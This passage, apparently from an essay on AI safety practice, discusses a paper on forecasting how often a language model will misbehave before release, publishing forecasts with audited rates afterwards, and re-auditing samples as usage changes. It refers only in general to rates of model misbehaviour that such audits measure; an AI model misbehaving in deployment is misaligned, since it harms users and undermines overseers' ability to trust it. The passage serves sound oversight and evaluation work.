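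Publishing the forecast before release and the audited rate afterwards would let outsiders see how large the errors usually are. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests including both in the safety documents that accompany new models. If the last four forecasts were wrong by factors of 1.3, 2, 1.5 and 9, readers would know not to rely too heavily on the fifth.

Calibrations also go out of date. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Changes in what users asked for, or in the instructions OpenAI gave the model, may explain some of this variation. A company that recalibrated only when it released a new model would miss such changes. Companies should therefore audit a fresh sample every few months, and also whenever people gain a new way to use the system, such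 as letting it send messages from their email accounts.
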